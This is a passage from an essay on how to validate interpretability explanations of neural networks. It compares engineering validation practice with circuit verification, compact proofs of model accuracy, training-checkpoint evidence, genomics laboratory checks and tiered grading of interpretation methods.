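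Whether an error of 0.57 degrees is acceptable depends on what the model is for. Oberkampf and Trucano (2007), in *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, distinguish between comparing a model with measurements, extrapolating it to the conditions of its intended use, and deciding whether it is accurate enough there. An engineer who can tolerate an error of two degrees might accept the equation for this bar, but would need a further argument to use it for a much thinner bar, which loses heat through its sides faster.

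A prediction made before the experiment is better evidence than agreement found afterwards, because analysts who know the right answer are tempted to adjust the model until it fits. Oberkampf and Trucano call this adjustment calibration. They consider it useful for predicting very similar cases, but say that validation requires data that wasn't used for calibration. The measurements must not depend on the program either. For example, if researchers in a shock-wave experiment measure density and pressure directly but use the program to calculate the temperature, they can't use that temperature to validate the program.

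Engineers often can't test a whole system, such as a nuclear power plant in an accident, so they build a hierarchy of simpler tests. Oberkampf and colleagues describe one for a hypersonic cruise missile. Experiments at the lowest level involve a single physical effect, such as turbulent flow over a simple body. The next level combines effects, such as turbulent flow over a heat shield that wears away. The higher levels cover the missile's subsystems, its main systems and finally the complete missile. Good measurements are usually possible only at the two lowest levels. The approach also assumes that confidence in the parts justifies confidence in the whole, which is a weaker assumption when the parts interact strongly.

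### What can researchers measure in a trained network?

Interpretability researchers have one advantage over engineers, which is that they can record every activation and repeat any run as often as they like, with almost no measurement error. But they can't record the algorithm. If they find a circuit by patching and then confirm it with a faithfulness score based on the same kind of patching, the check partly depends on the method under test, like the temperature in the shock-wave experiment. A better check would test whether the explanation predicts something that wasn't used to find it.

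In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested whether circuits in small networks that process images still work under slightly different conditions. Their baseline method, like ACDC, tries removing one component at a time. It leaves the component out if the remaining circuit's logits stay within a set distance of the full network's on a sample of images.

They then tested whether each circuit stays within that distance for every possible image close to the sampled ones. Because infinitely many images can't be run, they joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a range of inputs, then checked the difference between the outputs of the two halves. In another test, they kept the images fixed and varied the activations patched into the parts outside the circuit.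 The baseline had always set these activations to zero or their average. The table gives the percentage of circuits that passed.

| Data set | Nearby images | Other patches, circuit found with zeros | Other patches, circuit found with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
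| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

When Hadad and colleagues used the verifier during the search, every circuit passed, and the circuits were at most about a quarter larger. But the search took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit on average, compared with less than a second for the baseline. Current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

The low pass rates make the circuits look worse than they are. A circuit fails if it is wrong on even one image in the neighbourhood, so it could fail and still be right about almost every image anyone would show it. Verifiers also often use approximate bounds, so they may reject some good circuits.

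Passing isn't conclusive either, because several circuits can match a network on every possible input, as Méloux and colleagues found in XOR networks.

### New kinds of input

An explanation can fit every example a researcher looks at merely by coincidence. Suppose a network decides whether one sentence follows from another. It might work out who did what to whom, or it might only check whether the two sentences use the same words. Both explanations predict the same answer for most ordinary pairs of sentences, but they predict different answers when the words are the same and the roles are swapped, as when the network decides whether "The judge praised the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer praised the judge".

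Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explanations need this kind of test, with inputs that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. They cite McCoy and colleagues (2019), who showed that networks trained on standard data for this task can do well on similar data by relying on surface patterns, then fail on sentences built to expose that reliance. Interpretations can mislead in the same way. *Position* also cites Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who report that a neuron in the language model BERT can seem to stand for a simple concept partly because the researcher examined too narrow a range of texts.

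If the prediction fails, the explanation may still be right about the original inputs, because a network can use different mechanisms on different inputs. Engineers would treat the failure as showing where the model stops working. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend experiments just beyond the range in which they trust a model, to find out where that range ends.

Even if the prediction succeeds, the researcher may not have needed the explanation, because someone who had read a few hundred of the network's answers might have predicted the same behaviour without looking inside. A fair test would therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. Biderman and colleagues similarly recommend random baselines, because common measures of faithfulness can mislead on unfamiliar kinds of text.

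### Evidence from training

A network's training history provides evidence that depends less on the method used to interpret the network. Developers can save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can check whether a proposed mechanism appears at the same time as the ability it is supposed to explain.

The best-known case concerns induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. According to Biderman and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form abruptly early in training, just as models get better at using information from earlier in the prompt. Many other things change in a network at that stage, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the heads cause the improvement. Chen and colleagues tested for causation in a 2024 study of grammar. They had noticed that language models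 suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax before their grammar improves. By changing when this representation appeared, they confirmed that it contributed to the improvement.

Studying training can also show that an accurately described feature is unimportant. Some neurons in image classifiers are easy to describe because they respond to only one class of image. Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that this selectivity can harm a network's performance, and Ranadive and colleagues later explained it as a leftover from early training. A researcher could have described these neurons correctly and still learned little about how the finished network classifies images.

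Checkpoints also help settle how detailed a claim should be. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that the general mechanism behind a behaviour tends to stay the same across checkpoints and model sizes, while the components that carry it out keep changing. A claim about one named head may therefore hold only for the checkpoint studied, even if a claim about the mechanism holds for many networks. Even the link between induction heads and learning from the prompt can weaken later in training, as models memorise tasks and rely on the heads less.

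Researchers can also look for the training examples that produced a behaviour, but the result depends on how their method treats the order of the data. Examples seen late in training tend to have more influence on the finished model. A method that estimates what would happen if developers shuffled the data and trained again may therefore identify different examples from a method that takes the actual order as given. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse these two approaches. The developers of the most capable models also rarely publish their checkpoints or training data, so outsiders can seldom use this kind of evidence to study those models.

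### Proving a guarantee from an explanation

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test explanations of networks. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

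The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 49s combined.

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by checking them all, without any understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by how high an accuracy it can guarantee and how much computation the proof takes.

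Their explanation lets them skip most of the inputs. One proof, for instance, checks simpler sequences such as 50, 20, 20, 7 and 50, 3, 3, 7 instead of checking 50, 20, 3, 7 directly. If the network handles all the simpler sequences correctly, it must also handle 50, 20, 3, 7. Faster proofs simplify the network further. They set whatever the explanation doesn't cover to the values that would hurt performance most, whereas an ordinary ablation would use zeros or averages.

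| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 34.9% | 2 million |

The guarantee of 70.2% means that the explanation is too rough to rule out an error rate of about 30%, though the network's actual error rate may be lower. The guarantees were higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. This supports using the guarantees to measure how good an explanation is.

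Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used such proofs to compare three explanations of networks that combine permutations: one based on group representations, its rival based on cosets, and a new one that draws on both. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealised network and calculates the margin by which the right answer beats the others. It then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network can differ from the idealised one. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right.

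The program has to give a valid guarantee even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee. For permutations of five objects, the program using the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and took a third of the time needed to try every input. Neither earlier explanation led to a useful guarantee. The results for the other 55% of networks are harder to interpret, because a weak guarantee can result from either a wrong explanation or a clumsy proof.

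Compact proofs resemble solution verification, although Gross and colleagues don't make the comparison. Both apply to one case, need no answer key, and bound the error in a chosen quantity, so a proof about accuracy supports only claims about accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can apply the method to any causal explanation of how a network works, however they found it.

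The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors compound. If three factors in a product could each be 10% too large, the product could be 33% too large. Real errors often partly cancel, so worst-case estimates can be far too high. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the worst case, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a neural network don't build up, and errors have more chances to build up in deeper networks.

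Interpretability methods could be validated in stages, starting with small trained networks like these. Unlike planted networks, these networks learned their algorithms through ordinary training, and researchers can still check every input. Later stages might use single behaviours in small language models, then the same behaviours in larger ones. The multiplying errors suggest that this progression would be difficult, since success at each stage would be little evidence of how the parts interact at the next.

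### When a laboratory can check the answer

In genomics, researchers can compare an interpretation with the results of laboratory experiments. Some networks predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that helps control genes, will bind to a given stretch of DNA. An interpretation method scores each position in the DNA by its importance to the prediction, and the experiments show where the protein binds.

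Few genomics papers validate their interpretations thoroughly. *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) surveyed 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025 that mention interpretable machine learning. Of these, 86% used only one interpretation method. Nearly half relied on looking at the results and judging whether they made sense, and only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to check the interpretation. Most presented one to three successes and did not say how many other cases the researchers had examined. A language model extracted this information, and its answers agreed with a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time.

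Zhou and colleagues then tested five interpretation methods on three genomic models, using more than 88,000 sequences with known binding sites. The methods often gave conflicting results, and even the two most similar shared only about 13 of their 20 most important positions. For each sequence, Zhou and colleagues also measured what fraction of the known site overlapped the region a method scored highest. In one model, the typical overlap was above 0.5 for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding pattern. It was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 for MAX and GATA1, and close to zero for SP1 and TBP.

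The laboratory result tests the model and the interpretation together, so a miss doesn't necessarily mean that the method misdescribed the model. SP1 binds in regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, so a model could predict its binding fairly well by counting those letters and ignoring the site itself. An accurate interpretation of that model would also miss the site.

To test the interpretation alone, Zhou and colleagues masked the positions that each method ranked highest and checked how much the model's prediction changed. For SP1 and TBP, it hardly changed whichever method they used, so none of the methods had reliably found what drove the prediction. A model that counts letters may not depend on any small set of positions, in which case ranking positions is the wrong kind of explanation.

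When researchers do run laboratory experiments, Zhou and colleagues recommend that they randomly choose what to test from the whole range of importance scores, commit to the choice in advance and report every failure. Testing only the most promising cases would show little about how often a method is wrong.

### Grading the evidence

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, proposed grading interpretation methods on five tiers, which demand progressively stronger evidence.

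| Tier | What it demands |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model predicts well, and the method describes it faithfully and in a way that is useful for a stated task |
| 2 | Independent experts can review the results efficiently, preferably without knowing which ones are deliberate fakes |
| 3 | Similar inputs produce similar explanations, and different readers understand them in the same way |
| 4 | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including realistic ones with known answers |
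| 5 | The results suggest a new experiment or intervention, and its outcome confirms them |

Tests on planted networks belong in Tier 4, where they provide evidence about a method before anyone relies on it in open-ended situations. Engineers would run them much earlier, because reviewing a faulty program's output wastes experts' time. Sanchez and Yu's order makes more sense as a ranking of evidence by strength than as a schedule.

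They gave one of their highest sets of grades to iterative random forests, which predict outcomes with many decision trees and pick out combinations of inputs that repeatedly occur together. In a study of an inherited heart disease, the method suggested five genes or pairs of genes, and laboratory experiments confirmed four. This is encouraging, but a method whose suggestions are right only half the time would do at least as well in about 19% of such studies. The grades are also not independent, because Yu helped develop all four methods they assessed, and iterative random forests inspired the tiers.

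A method for finding circuits of attention heads did less well. Researchers had applied it to a language model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports, and specialists found that it highlighted medically relevant words. Sanchez and Yu judged that the method partly met the first four tiers and did not address the fifth. They doubt that doctors can translate a circuit of attention heads into a medical reason for a grade.

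Generative causal testing, which did reach the fifth tier, comes close to an engineer's validation experiment. Researchers first train a model to predict brain activity from language and use it to guess which concepts activate a particular brain region. A language model then writes new stories designed to activate that region, and the researchers scan people's brains to see whether the region responds. They commit to a prediction before they take the measurement. Their success rates varied and were generally below 80%.

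These experiments confirmed claims about hearts and brains, not about the models that suggested them. A decision-tree model could point to the right genes even if the researchers had misunderstood how it worked. When researchers try to explain a language model's behaviour, the model is itself the object of study, so they have no heart or brain to examine. The closest equivalent would be to use the explanation to predict the result of an untried intervention or training run, record the prediction, and then carry out that intervention or run.
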